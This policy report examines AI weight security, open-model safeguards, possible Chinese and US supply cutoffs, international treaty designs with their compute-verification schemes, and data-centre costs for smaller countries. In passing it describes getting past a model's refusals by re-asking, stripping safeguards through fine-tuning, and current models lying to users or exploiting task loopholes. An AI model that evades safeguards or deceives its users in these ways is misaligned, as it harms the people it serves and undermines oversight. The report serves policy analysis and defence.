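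Thieves can also publish the models they steal. If they did so on release day, the lag for that model would fall to zero for everyone, including criminals who could not have broken into the developer's systems themselves. Nobody has confirmed a theft from a frontier developer, so the lags were measured while any thieves kept their copies private. The lags might be shorter if protection were worse.

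### When protection becomes more valuable

If the gap between open and closed models widened, stealing closed models would become more rewarding, as the last column of the table shows. The gap could widen if rivals could no longer imitate closed models, as in Carnegie's Chokepoint World scenario, or if open developers ran short of chips.

The change would be sharper if developers stopped publishing their best models. No open model would later match them, and theft would become one of the few ways for the newest abilities to spread. Secure data centres take years to build, so this possibility is a reason to make modest preparations even while open models are plentiful.

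Some abilities would justify strong protection even if open models were only four months behind. If a model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, a single attack in that time could do irreversible harm. The usual argument against protection, that everyone will soon have the model anyway, would then be a reason to worry about the open release too.

### Open weights cannot be recalled

Criminals can keep a copy of an open model permanently, just as a ministry can, and the developer cannot repair a weakness in its safeguards after release. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but asking again a few times got around the refusals. Open models are cheap for attackers too. A long run on a simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with the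 comparable closed models.

Gomes accepts that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, but replies that closed models have a similar weakness. Researchers led by Qi weakened the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through the company's service, for less than 20 cents. The two weaknesses are only partly comparable, because OpenAI can check what customers submit for fine-tuning and close their accounts, while no one can do this for a copy of an open model on a private machine.

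Gomes would build some of the control into the chips, which could record training runs and limit unapproved work. But chips already in use lack these features, as Gomes acknowledges, and someone would have to decide which work to approve. A country that chose open models to escape foreign control might not want a foreign chipmaker or government to make that decision.

Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users damaged a model's safety training while adapting it. Standard tests often missed the change. A ministry that fine-tunes an open model should therefore test the adapted version rather than rely on results for the original.

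These objections count more against publishing dangerous models than against using those already published. A country that refuses to use Kimi K3 deprives its own defenders of a tool that attackers can still use. A government that funds a new model, however, can still choose whether to publish it, and publishing would be irreversible.

### If Beijing or Washington stops the supply

Chinese developers provide nearly all of the world's up-to-date open language models, according to the July 2026 article *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. That month, China's commerce ministry talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Soon afterwards, President Xi Jinping praised openness in a speech that also called for security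 and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against security and control.

In October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, gives three of the thresholds for models:

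- training that used 10<sup>26</sup> calculations
- two trillion parameters
- a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is above the second threshold. The draft rules would not cover online services and apps. Foreigners might then be able to rent China's best models but not download them, and so would lose the protection against withdrawal that makes open models attractive. The ministries took comments until 15 November and called the controls limited, so the final rules could be milder. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the proposal as Beijing showing that it can stop the flow of open models, though it is not doing so now.

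The US government cannot stop Moonshot from publishing a model, but it could forbid American cloud companies to host it or press allies not to use it. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the closed models a country uses and its open fallback could then both depend on American decisions.

Neither government can erase copies that other countries have already stored, but those copies would fall behind newer models. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's score on Epoch AI's index rose by about one point a month. If frontier models kept improving at that rate, an open model that started 8 points behind and was not replaced would be about 20 points behind after a year. That is roughly the gap between the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-5. Such a model could still sort logs and translate letters, but it would be a weak defense against an attacker with the newest tools.

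### A middle course, and which weights to guard

*Beyond the Binary*, which Özcan and colleagues wrote for CFG, proposes a tiered system instead of closing all advanced models. A model's risk would determine how openly its developer releases it. Developers would publish weights only if they had credible evidence that they could keep the risks under control, and would restrict or withhold models that could do serious harm. Özcan and colleagues do not want one rule for all open models because the models vary widely, and even among the ten most downloaded open text models, some are about 400 times larger than others.

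The proposal addresses a real gap, since one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes something similar after hardly any testing. But it is hard to show that an open model's risks are under control when users can remove its safeguards. In practice, the decision would probably depend on what the model can do and how well defenders have prepared. Outside the EU, countries without leading developers also have little power over a company like Moonshot.

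Countries without leading AI developers can still apply the idea to models they own. Before a government published a national model, a testing institute could compare it with the best open ones. The government could publish the model if it added no dangerous ability, or otherwise withhold it while defenders repaired their systems.

The same comparison helps a government decide where to spend money on protection.

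| Weights in the country | What to guard |
|---|---|
| A foreign closed frontier model | The weights, to the standard the developer requires |
| A model with a dangerous ability that no open model has | The weights, at SL3 or above, and SL4 if states are likely to want them |
| An open model adapted with secret or personal data | The adapted weights, because they may reveal the data |
| A model trained to find flaws in the state's own systems | The adapted weights and the list of flaws |
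| An ordinary open model | The integrity of the copy, but not its secrecy |

A ministry could use ordinary open models for most of its work and reserve the expensive site for the cases in the first four rows of the table. It should repeat the comparison whenever a strong new open model appears. The second row may then no longer apply, but a model adapted with patient records will need protection as long as the records themselves need it.

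## The case for an international agreement

A secure site can protect patient records and dangerous models inside a country, but it has no effect on what developers build elsewhere, which supporters of an international agreement consider the greater danger. The *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone, anywhere builds superhuman AI with present methods.

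### What security at home leaves out

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, full draft) defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. According to the paper, there is no way to be sure that such a system would behave as intended. Developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, and they cannot edit its weights to give it a chosen goal. Today's models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks, although their developers try to prevent it. If a superintelligence did the same, every country would suffer, including one that had perfectly secured its own models' weights.

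Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance would justify a halt. A government that thinks the chance is close to zero has much less reason to accept one, though it may still worry about domination. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, so other countries would never catch up.

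A country could also strengthen its defences against the AI that others build. This would reduce the harm from ordinary criminals but offer little protection against a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may always take fewer resources to carry out than to prevent. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have capable models before defenders have repaired their systems.

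One country cannot solve the problem by stopping its own work. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up.

### Four designs

The four proposals below differ most in who has to act first. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, would have middle powers begin without the superpowers, while MIRI's draft would begin with the superpowers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would let development continue under supervision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would make the supply of advanced chips depend on good regulation.

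| Design | Who must join | What it bans or checks | What happens to those who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-power plan | Countries with at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population | Research that could lead to superintelligence | Trade limits, then sanctions, embargoes and economic isolation; in extreme cases, a claimed right of self-defence |
| MIRI's draft | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | Large training runs, some research, and every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | No AI chips, import bans on their AI services, sanctions, then seizure or disruption of projects |
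| Conditional treaty | In practice, the states where developers train the largest models | Models, information security and company management | Testing institutes can pause a project they consider too dangerous |
| Agency and chips agreement | Chip exporters, and any country that wants advanced chips | National rules on frontier training, and later data centres | No imports of advanced chips |

### Starting without the superpowers

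The Conjecture and ControlAI plan takes effect only once enough countries have signed, so a government can join early without provoking Washington or Beijing while the group is still weak. By a rough estimate, the European Union and India together would barely meet both thresholds.

Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and limit imports of outsiders' AI services. The agreement would set penalties in advance for each type of dangerous research, and all members would impose them together, so that retaliation would fall on the whole group. The plan suggests borrowing Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft for the technical rules. Conjecture and ControlAI hope that each superpower would eventually see a chance to weaken its rival by joining.

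GDP and population are poor measures of this group's power over AI. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory. A coalition could reach both thresholds without the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan, but would then have few essential parts to withhold.

According to the plan, economic isolation may not stop a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach, in which case members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the plan an "admirably honest account of what it would take", but sees no way Washington would let other countries dictate its AI policy.

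### MIRI's limits on training and chips

MIRI's draft measures training in *floating-point operations* (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and developers may use only listed techniques |
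| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is below the amount of training compute some developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. South Korea's A.X K1 probably also exceeded the limit if its chips were similar to Nvidia's H100, so the draft would stop South Korea from training a successor of that size.

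The limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to *clusters*, groups of chips in one place or with fast links between them. Countries would have to declare anything larger and let inspectors in. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Sixteen H100s training at half their maximum speed in 8-bit precision would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

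The limit also covers memory. 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, while Kimi K3's published weights take up 1,560 gigabytes. Under MIRI's draft, a ministry that ran this model on its own machines would therefore have to declare those machines, even if it never trained a model. This would weaken one of the main attractions of open models.

MIRI would also ban research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a level that takes 16 H100s two years to reach today would take them eight months a year from now, and under three months two years from now. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think the chip limits would soon fail without this ban.

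The United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council, and each could veto decisions. Other states could join debates by invitation but would have no vote. They would have duties, but the council members would pay the regular budget.

MIRI expects small countries to hesitate because monitoring is expensive for them, so its proposed agreement would offer technical help, shared costs and access to the coalition's computing clusters. Countries that stay out would get no new chips, and their existing ones would gradually wear out. A member that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help put its large clusters out of use. It would still face sanctions or sabotage if it then tried to build superintelligence.

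### A treaty with conditions

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would allow large training runs if they passed audits of the model, the protection of its weights and other information, and the company's risk management. An international network of testing institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development.

The treaty would need an agreed compute threshold, and existing proposals range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a factor of 10,000. Most call for revising the threshold regularly as training becomes more efficient.

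The audits of models are the weakest part of the treaty. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK institute's statement that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, so someone would have to decide what to do when the results are unclear. Righetti, a researcher they discuss, wants tests that would clearly persuade officials that a model is dangerous, such as a trial of whether it helps amateurs make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil want developers to prove that a model is safe. Their rule would make the treaty much stricter, because an unclear result would stop the project.

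The existing network of institutes would also have to change a lot, since it only shares methods and China is not a member. A power to pause American projects but not Chinese ones would be hard to defend in Washington. The network would also need some further penalty for states that refused to join.

### Chips in return for regulation

Belfield's penalty could fill that gap. The design borrows from nuclear energy, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects sites and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits the spread of weapons. An international AI agency would grow out of the network of testing institutes. It would first run evaluations, then set common safeguards, and later try out inspections of data centres. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI.

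A separate Secure Chips Agreement would restrict advanced chips to countries whose regulation the agency had certified. Each chip would have a unique number in a register, and inspectors would make random checks to confirm that chips were at their registered locations.

Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item on the main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. This advantage depends on frontier training continuing to need huge numbers of chips, and Belfield admits that the proposals would be much less convincing if developers found far more efficient training methods.

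For a chip-importing country, the arrangement would resemble the American rule of January 2025 that offered more chips in return for better security, but an international agency would judge the country's safeguards, which might make the conditions more predictable. Some importers would matter a great deal because they could host very large training runs. In 2024 Belfield estimated that the largest training run possible in 2030 would need about five gigawatts, the planned size of the Abu Dhabi campus.

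### From declared chips to checked use

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that a country has told the truth about the computing it declares, and that it is not hiding other computing.

Suppose a country has 1,000 H100s that run an open model for its ministries, and has promised not to train anything above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. One possible chain of checks, combining several proposals, would be:

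1. The government registers the site's location, chip types, serial numbers and network links. MIRI's draft allows 120 days for this and requires an update at least every 90 days.
2. Inspectors count the chips, compare the serial numbers with sales records, and install cameras to show whether any chips leave.
3. The operator logs every job in a form that keeps the ministries' data confidential.
4. Power meters or network sensors, which both sides have examined for tampering, record what the chips are doing.
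5. Inspectors choose some jobs at random and repeat parts of them on a separate cluster that both sides trust. A different result suggests that the log is false.
6. Inspectors add up the time that the verified jobs took and check that too little remains for a banned training run.
7. Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies provide evidence of any chips that the country did not declare.

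The sixth step becomes harder as the site grows. At the speed MIRI assumes, one H100 performs about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, or 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> a day. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP therefore takes:

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup>) ≈ 11,700 chip-days

| H100s at the site | Time for a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Share of the site's yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|
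| 100 | 117 days | 32% |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 0.3% |

At the 1,000-chip site, inspectors must account for about 97 per cent of the year's computing. At a site with 10,000 chips, an error of 1 per cent would leave room for three banned runs. Large training runs are usually less efficient than these figures assume, so the true margins are somewhat wider, but inspectors of a very large site would still need a method that does not depend on exact accounting.

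*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests limiting the links between chips. For example, groups of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but very slow external ones. The slow links would carry text to and from users, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train one model across many groups. A single group of 128 H100s could still reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but this would take about three months, giving inspectors several opportunities to detect the training.

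Most of this technology is not ready. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced serious attacks. Their working paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews and has not been formally peer reviewed. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could replace much of the missing technology if governments allowed enough access.

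Small clusters of hidden chips may be hard to find. Baker and colleagues deal with projects that use thousands of chips for several months, whereas MIRI's draft requires countries to declare any cluster of more than 16 chips. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and say detection may become quite difficult below 100. Enforcing the 16-chip limit would therefore depend heavily on honest governments and local police.

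### Why verification depends on weight security

An agreement might limit how countries use a powerful model as well as how they train it. Inspectors can check limits on use only if they know where every copy is running. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to keep the weights inside one highly secure data centre and monitor it closely. If someone steals a copy, inspectors may still find full compliance at that data centre while the thief breaks the rules elsewhere.

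Theft would also weaken MIRI's limit on further training. Sixteen H100s, which nobody has to declare, could carry out 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of training in about ten weeks, so a thief could exceed the limit if the stolen model were small enough to train on them.

Published models are already beyond this kind of control. MIRI's draft allows people to keep using them and bans only large amounts of further training. A middle power that wants rules on the use of dangerous models therefore has a reason to support restrictions on publishing future ones.

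Inspectors could also use some of the equipment that protects model weights. A limit on outgoing data can also prevent a site from joining a larger training run. Confidential computing could show that the model under test is the same one the country uses. Scher and Thiergart warn that today's chips may not be secure enough to prove this when a state is trying to cheat.

Verification also creates new copies of models that need protection. Under MIRI's draft, the international technical body could ask for saved versions of a model during an approved training run, including the final version. Intelligence services interested in those models would target the body's storage, so it would need at least as much protection as the original sites.

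### Neutral sites and inspectors

The separate cluster in the fifth step is the best opportunity for a middle power. It would handle code, data and perhaps weights from rival states, which would not want to send them to each other's territory. The Centre for Future Generations suggested that European high-security data centres could serve as neutral ground for this purpose.

The host would have to convince both sides that neither it nor the other side could copy the material. American and Chinese engineers would probably want to examine the building, the chips and the software before anyone used them. China would especially want to inspect the chips, because they would almost certainly be American designs. A NATO member might find it hard to win China's trust, and a country with Chinese network equipment might have the same problem with the United States.

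RAND's inference site runs fixed software, so it would not suit inspectors who have to repeat many different jobs. The inspectors' cluster could be fairly small. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with small clusters that several parties can guard together, and a middle power could build one for practice before any treaty exists.

Testing institutes could provide some of the inspectors. Their staff know how to run a model, read its logs and notice when a test has gone wrong, but few are trained to recognise an altered chip or calibrate a power meter. Because specialists in checking chip use are scarce everywhere, an institute that hired two or three hardware engineers now could make a noticeable difference.

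Those inspectors' authority would depend on the agreement's design. Scholefield and Belfield propose building on the network of institutes, which could give British, Japanese or Kenyan staff real authority. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors would approve the training runs, while other countries' experts would work mainly for the technical body.

### A step towards agreement or a substitute

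MIRI and Belfield both expect an agreement to develop in stages, starting with modest steps that countries can take now. Scher and Thiergart list weight security among the measures that need an early start, because it will take years to develop and a crisis might not leave enough time. They also note that good verification methods have helped bring about past agreements. The national measures described in earlier sections would give negotiators trained staff, tested equipment and a secure building.

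Scher and Thiergart write in the same paper that international cooperation may be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if export controls and very strong protection of weights preserve the American lead. The US government could then control frontier development through its own laws. The worry is that an American official could reasonably take this as an argument for stronger security instead of a treaty.

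This argument does not work for other countries, since better American security would leave them just as exposed to whatever American companies build. Their governments could still lose interest in a treaty for other reasons. A country that earns money from American data centres, or has traded land and power for access to new models, would lose income if an agreement stopped training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Hosting data centres might therefore reduce a government's interest in an agreement more than guarding weights or testing models would, because it gives the host a stake in continued development.

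New AI projects outside the two leading countries could also make negotiations harder. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that coordination gets harder as development spreads, because negotiators have more parties to satisfy. A secure site that only runs or tests models adds little to this problem, while a national effort to reach the frontier adds much more.

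Security can also hide violations. A shielded building with few staff and no outside connection is well protected against spies, but also a good place for secret training. Whistleblowing and interviews, the checks closest to ready, become less reliable when a project has a small, loyal workforce. Strong physical security may also make a project harder to disrupt covertly, as *Against racing to AGI* points out, and MIRI's draft relies on disruption as a last resort.

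Inspectors can overcome much of this if they are allowed inside. Power meters and network sensors work just as well in a shielded building, and they are easier to fit if the architects leave room for them. A government planning a secure data centre could include that room, publish the number of chips, and agree in advance how inspectors would enter without seeing confidential data. A site designed without inspections in mind might need expensive changes later, and its owner would have an excuse to refuse inspectors.

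Military sites are the hardest for an agreement to cover. Article V of MIRI's draft covers every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with no exception for defence. The European data centres that the Centre for Future Generations proposes for armed forces and intelligence services would therefore have to be registered and open to foreign inspectors. If negotiators exempted military sites, any country could run a banned project in one. Belfield's agency might begin with civilian sites, but it would eventually have to decide whether to include military ones.

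## What the measures cost

Fitting an AI data centre with power meters for inspectors adds little to its price, because most of the money goes on chips. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), cites a Bank of America estimate that chips, servers and other computing equipment make up about 80 per cent of the capital cost. The rest goes on buildings, electrical systems, cooling and generators. Guards, delays and idle chips can easily cost more than thicker walls.

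### Staff and years for each security level

Cost and effort rise significantly from one security level to the next, according to RAND. Its staffing guidelines allow a rough estimate of personnel costs. If each member of a security team costs $250,000 a year, including taxes, training and office space, the two dozen people RAND suggests for SL3 would cost $6 million a year, and the hundred it suggests for SL4 would cost $25 million. Equipment and attack exercises would cost extra.

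SL5 takes years as well as money. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The Task Force says developers must start now on buildings, hardware orders and staff vetting. The chips also need security features that take years to develop, and customers can influence a chip only while its maker is still designing it. A small country has little hope of influencing chip design, so its route to SL5 depends largely on what the big developers persuade chipmakers to build. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to get the United States to SL5.

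A country that needs SL5 sooner could limit itself to running finished models, which RAND considers possible at that level with existing technology. RAND's 2024 guide suggests that organisations that must rise several levels within a few years start the slowest higher-level measures while still working on the lower levels.

### Carnegie's data-centre model

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. The calculation has five steps:

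1. Estimate what the chips, building, power, staff and taxes cost in each country.
2. Estimate revenue, assuming that an Nvidia GB200 chip at first earns $10 an hour and is busy 70 per cent of the time.
3. Add up the income and spending over 12 years, with new chips every four years.
4. Add a value for the business at the end, equal to eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.
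5. Discount later sums by about 6 per cent a year after inflation, because money is worth more the sooner it arrives.

The result for a site in the United States is roughly $10 billion in 2025 dollars. The table shows how much of that the owner would lose if something went wrong.

| Change at the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
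| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |

The Economist reported in July 2026, citing Carnegie, that a nine-month delay harms a data centre's economics nearly as much as doubling its lifetime electricity bill. The paper's table has no nine-month figure, but the midpoint between its six-month and one-year losses is $448 million, about the same as the loss from doubled electricity prices. The match is only approximate because the model discounts money in whole years, so a delay that pushes a chip purchase into the following year can appear to save money.

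Delays are common outside the fastest countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it takes 22 months to get from project approval to the first running chips in the United Arab Emirates (not counting any delay from the war), 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. They have only moderate-to-low confidence in the figures outside the United States, which they based on their own judgement of a few projects in each country.

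A host country can vet the staff and shield the rooms while a site waits for electricity, so that this work doesn't delay the opening. If inspectors find a fault just before opening and the repair takes three months, a commercial operator loses about as much as an SL4 security team costs in seven years.

Rules that reduce the site's revenue could be even more expensive. In the model, 5 per cent more revenue raises the value of the site by about 8.5 per cent, or $850 million. If an equal fall in revenue lowers the value by as much, a limit on outgoing data that drove away one customer in twenty would reduce the value more than a year's delay would. This is a reason to reserve SL4 for sites that need it. The model is of little help to a government running its own site for classified work, because the site sells nothing and a delay would mean a loss of protection rather than revenue.

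### Costs outside the budget

Security measures slow research. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would reduce productivity the most, including whether they were worth it. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage uses "security doomer" for people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much. He finds the view reasonable but thinks that protection is sometimes worth the effort, especially for model weights.

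The slowdown has several causes. The SL5 standard's limits on moving data between weight enclaves might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. RAND's SL5 allows only software that the organisation wrote itself or got from an extremely reliable source. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that a list of all the software that researchers at a frontier laboratory use would be longer than the post. These restrictions affect a national developer, but most do not affect a country that only runs finished models.

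Strict vetting shrinks the pool of recruits. Governments can check their own citizens' pasts more easily than those of foreigners, so a small country that relies on foreign engineers may lose some of its best candidates. The SL5 standard requires two cleared people together in the most sensitive areas. Keeping two people there at all hours takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine full-time staff, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

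Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Outside researchers cannot report flaws in a system whose design they have never seen, so the owner has to pay for more simulated attacks to find them.

Much of the budget goes abroad, usually to American companies. If computing equipment makes up 80 per cent of a data centre's capital cost and lasts four years, a country has to repeat most of that spending about every four years. Each purchase may need a new export licence.

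Phillips-Robins and colleagues also roughly estimated the cost of becoming a target. Before accounting for the war with Iran, they found that a data centre in the Emirates was worth 3.5 per cent more than one in the United States. They then tested two scenarios.

| | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
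| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital cost | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with an American site | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

On a site worth about $10 billion, the swing is roughly $500 million in the short war and $1.1 billion in the long one. The cost could be higher. One estimate in the same paper puts war insurance in the Gulf at $5 million for $100 million of cover, after a nineteen-fold rise. If that buys a year's cover, the rate is five times that in the long-war scenario, although an operator might insure only part of the site.

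### Three options for a small rich country

Suppose a small rich country can afford only one of three things: a testing institute, a share in a regional high-security data centre, or its own data centre. It cannot afford to build its own frontier model. The Economist notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion, and according to Woodward and Rogoyski, each year at the frontier costs 2 to 3.5 times as much as the year before.

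The example combines published figures with assumptions.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one employee | $250,000 a year | Assumed |
| Institute's staff | 40 | The 30 researchers AISI had in May 2024, plus 10 others (assumed) |
| Institute's rented chips | 64 for a quarter of the year, at $10.50 an hour each | Moonshot's minimum for running Kimi K3; lowest on-demand GB200 price in Carnegie's paper (May 2026); length of use assumed |
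| Institute's test servers and fees for closed models | $1.5 million a year | Assumed |
| Size of the data centre | 5 megawatts | About the draw of Britain's Isambard-AI |
| Price before hardening | $50 million a megawatt | Scaled down from $50 billion a gigawatt |
| Hardening to SL4 | Doubles all costs except computing equipment | Assumed |
| Data centre's staff | 120 | RAND's 100 security staff for SL4, plus 20 technicians (assumed) |
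| Electricity | $150 a megawatt-hour | Assumed |
| Regional share | One-fifth of the same site, plus five staff of the country's own | Assumed |

The institute's yearly cost is:

40 × $250,000 + 64 × $10.50 × 2,190 hours + $1.5 million ≈ $13 million

The data centre costs $250 million before hardening. A fifth of that, $50 million, pays for everything except computing equipment, so hardening adds another $50 million. Its yearly running cost is:

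120 × $250,000 + 43,800 megawatt-hours × $150 ≈ $37 million

| Option | To set up | Each year | Over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute | Little | $13 million | $52 million |
| One-fifth of a regional site | $60 million | $9 million | $94 million |
| National site | $300 million | $37 million | $446 million |

The comparison covers four years, the life of one set of chips in Carnegie's model. The building would last longer, so the comparison somewhat overstates the relative cost of the two data-centre options. Halving the assumed cost of staff would not change the order of the options. The assumption about hardening is the weakest. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* adds only 7 to 10 per cent to construction costs for liquid cooling. Underground halls could add far more, but even if hardening tripled the non-equipment costs, the national site's total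 would rise by only another $50 million.

Sharing a site saves money mainly on guards. If the country built a one-megawatt site alone, with the same security team and technicians, it would pay about $185 million over four years, almost twice the price of an equal share in the regional site.

The national site would also need enough work to keep its chips busy about half the time before it became cheaper than renting. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, runs an estimated 100,000 GB200 chips on just over 200 megawatts, so five megawatts would power about 2,500. Spread over four years of continuous use, the national site's cost comes to about $5 per chip-hour. If ministries used the chips only a fifth of the time, each useful hour would cost about $25, compared with $10.50 for a rented chip. If the chips are busy less than about half the time, the government pays extra for secrecy and independence,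 which may still be worth it for intelligence work.

These options do different jobs, so they cannot be compared on cost alone. An institute does not protect classified data, and a country with a data centre still needs trained evaluators to assess models. A country with no sensitive weights or data would get most from testing, and could start with five specialists for $1.25 million a year. It would also see results sooner, since Britain went from one AI researcher to more than 30 in 11 months. A country that needs a strong model for secret work should first consider sharing a regional site. A national site makes sense mainly if the country can use its full capacity and has no partner it trusts enough to share with, or if a foreign developer pays for much of it.

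### The case for ordinary cyber security

Critics could argue that the same money would do more good in ordinary cyber security. Assuming one security engineer costs $1 million over four years, the money for the national site would pay for 446 engineers, the regional share for 94, and the institute for 52. Many small countries would struggle to hire 446 engineers, but most could use a few dozen.

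The evidence for this view is good. Woodward and Rogoyski write that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. Criminals can exploit old flaws for years. RAND describes ransomware that attacked systems between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified between 2010 and 2012. It also cites an estimate that NotPetya, a destructive program that spread to many organisations, cost more than $10 billion.

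A country that has only users and public systems to protect should fund patching before any data centre. This argument is weaker against hiring a few testing specialists, who cost little and can tell the engineers which systems need attention first.

It is also weaker where valuable weights are present. Up to SL2, a ministry and the owner of a model would buy much the same things, because RAND's SL2 consists mainly of security fundamentals and industry best practice. Their spending diverges at SL3, where the owner has to deal with organised crime and with insiders, such as an employee who could copy the model, which patching a tax office's systems would not prevent.

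Faster progress in AI would strengthen the case both for patching systems and for protecting models from theft. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one 18 months earlier. That improvement makes unpatched systems more dangerous and the models themselves more worth stealing.

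### What countries can share

Countries save the most by sharing things that cost about the same however many users they have, such as a guarded site, an elite team that runs attack exercises, a laboratory that examines chips for tampering, and a library of test tasks. Ten ministries can use the same test of an open model, but each partner still needs separate tests for its own language and public services.

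Repairs are harder to share because each agency needs people who know its systems and have the authority to switch them off, and each country needs someone to answer an urgent warning at night.

Partners also have to agree on how to divide the costs. Equal shares are simple, but a country that uses half the chips should probably pay more than one that uses a tenth. The partners could split the cost of guards and buildings equally, since these are needed however much each country uses the chips, and charge for chips and electricity by the hour.

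### Who pays for a foreign company's weights

A developer that places its model in another country earns the revenue and would lose the most commercially from a theft, so it makes sense for the developer and the site's operator to pay for encryption, access controls and the security team. They will probably spend too little if left alone, as IAPS warns. RAND reviewed security rules in other high-risk industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that oversight bodies had introduced them because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. A host country can include similar rules in a building permit.

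The host government would pay for what only a state can do, such as counterintelligence and air defence. It would also pay the extra cost of any rooms it reserves for its own secret work. If the site serves mainly foreign customers, the host could recover some of these costs through a security fee. Brookings raises the possibility of new US commitments to defend AI sites abroad, which would shift part of the cost to American taxpayers.

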